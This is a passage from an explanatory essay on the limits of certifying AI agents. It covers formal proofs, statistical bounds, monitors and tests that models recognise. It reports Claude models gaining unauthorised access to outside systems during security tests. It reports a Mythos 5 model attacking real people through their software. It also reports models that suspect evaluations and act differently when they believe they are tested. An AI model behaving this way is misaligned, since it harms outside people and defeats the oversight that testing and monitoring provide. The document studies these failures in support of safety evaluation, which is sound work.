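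One of those six runs shows why the final check matters. The first network met the requirement but chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. The language model then revised the weights, which raised this figure to 98.4%, but the revised network met the requirement with probability 0. The 98.4% counts every state equally, including those the taxi never reaches, so it doesn't show whether the requirement holds. After Storm reported the failure, the language model repaired the network in one round.

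Gross also tested the six taxi networks from the main experiment on a third job. All six complete two jobs with probability 1, but two of them complete all three jobs with probability 0. A certificate for two jobs is therefore no evidence that a network will complete a third. Likewise, a certificate for 30 steps does not cover later steps.

These certificates are exact, up to a small numerical error, because Storm had a complete model of each environment, the largest of which had 16,496 states. The approach suits cases where a language model designs a controller for a well-understood machine, but it would not certify the same language model answering email.

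### A simulation with a connection to the internet

A model of the environment can be wrong about something much simpler than physics, such as whether a machine is connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the open internet.

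Suppose an engineer had proved that no action in this test environment could affect an outside computer. The proof would have been correct for her model of the network, which had no outside connection, but it would have failed for the real network because the list of possible next states was incomplete. A proof about the water tank fails for the same reason when the inflow exceeds 2 litres a second.

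The same mistake also changed what counted as a failure. A security test may require breaking into a simulated computer, but breaking into a real one is a violation. A grading program that assumed the environment was sealed would have recorded some of the worst runs as successes.

All four cases came from tests that one outside partner had built, so a single false premise affected many runs. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained the fourth. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and nothing else as serious. A failure that the search misses makes a statistical bound too low. It would have been easy to test the premise before each run by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment.

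### Which tasks, and how many independent runs

For deployed agents, the closest thing to a shield is a monitor, often a second language model that reads the agent's actions and reasoning and can block an action. No proof guarantees the monitor's judgement, so its miss rate has to be measured in tests, and the result may not hold for the next agent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

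A statistical certificate for an agent or its monitor needs test runs drawn from the distribution of tasks in deployment. The taxiing robot always starts on the centreline, so its engineer can reproduce that distribution. An agent's tasks come from its users, who ask for different things as they learn what it can do. A developer could draw a random sample of last month's requests, but could replay only the opening request of each conversation, because the user's later messages were replies to the old agent and a new agent would have received different ones. The corrections for distribution shift need a likelihood ratio or a bound on the size of the shift, and it is unclear how a developer would obtain either here.

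Independence is also doubtful. Two runs may edit the same files, or one may read a web page that an earlier run changed. Attackers share the prompts that work, so one success leads to many more attempts of the same kind. The order of the runs then matters, which violates even the weaker assumption of exchangeability.

Test suites often repeat a small number of scenarios, so their runs are not independent. Suppose that 1,000 runs consist of 20 scenarios with 50 runs each, and that the agent misbehaves in eight runs, all in the same scenario. Its misbehaviour rate is 0.8% overall but 16% in that scenario, and an attacker who finds the scenario can use it repeatedly. An estimate of how many kinds of task cause misbehaviour has a sample size of 20, with one failure. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of tasks affected would be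 21.6%.

### Tests that the model recognises

A language model can also detect that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

If the model considers that it might be in a test in 96% of test runs but only rarely in ordinary use, test and deployment runs are not exchangeable, because a reader could tell most of the transcripts apart. This alone does not invalidate a certificate, which uses only whether each run passed or failed. Test results could still be representative if the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. cheema (2026) calls this property evaluation invariance in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The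 certificate then depends on this property, so someone has to measure it.

Some evidence suggests that a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. In Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge model found that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how large the effect is, or whether it makes the model look safer or less safe than it is.

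A model that thinks it is being tested might behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it thinks nothing in the test is real. During an AISI test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people through the software they use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. Newer models have behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that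 Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is improved training or awareness of the test.

### What a misbehaviour rate of 0.8% certifies

Suppose that an agent misbehaves in eight of 1,000 test runs, and that its developer expects a million runs after release. Under the ideal assumption that all the runs are i.i.d., the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the misbehaviour rate is 1.44% with 95% confidence. That means at most about 14,400 cases of misbehaviour after release, give or take a few hundred for chance. The lower bound, also at 95% confidence, is about 4,000 cases, so the developer should expect thousands of runs to go wrong.

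More testing would bring the upper bound closer to the true failure rate. With 200 failures in 25,000 runs, again 0.8%, the bound falls to 0.90%, or 9,000 cases in a million.

These limits apply to misbehaviour of any severity. If none of the eight failures was severe, the zero-failure rule bounds the rate of severe misbehaviour at 0.3%, or up to 3,000 cases in a million runs. To certify a rate of one in a million, the developer would need about three million test runs without a severe case.

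Suppose that in 96% of test runs, but never in deployment, the model considers that it might be in a test. Very different agents could then produce the same test result, as this table shows (ignoring sampling error).

| Misbehaviour rate when the model suspects a test | Rate when it does not | Rate measured in testing | Cases in a million deployment runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83% | 0% | 0.8% | 0 |
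| 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 8,000 |
| 0.42% | 10% | 0.8% | 100,000 |
| 0% | 20% | 0.8% | 200,000 |

Running more tests of the same kind would not show which row is correct. The developer could look separately at the 4% of test runs in which the model did not suspect a test, but 1,000 runs would contain only about 40 of these. If none of the 40 went wrong, the misbehaviour rate in such runs could still be as high as 7.2%, or 72,000 in a million. Those 40 runs may also involve unusually simple tasks, or the model may have suspected a test without writing it down.

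Deployment provides better data. If the developer releases the agent to a limited group and reviews a random sample of their runs, the sample includes real tasks and whatever the model infers about them. If reviewers find no misbehaviour in 3,000 runs, the misbehaviour rate for that group over that period is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This bound holds only if the reviewers recognise misbehaviour when they see it, and it does not cover new users or new kinds of attack.
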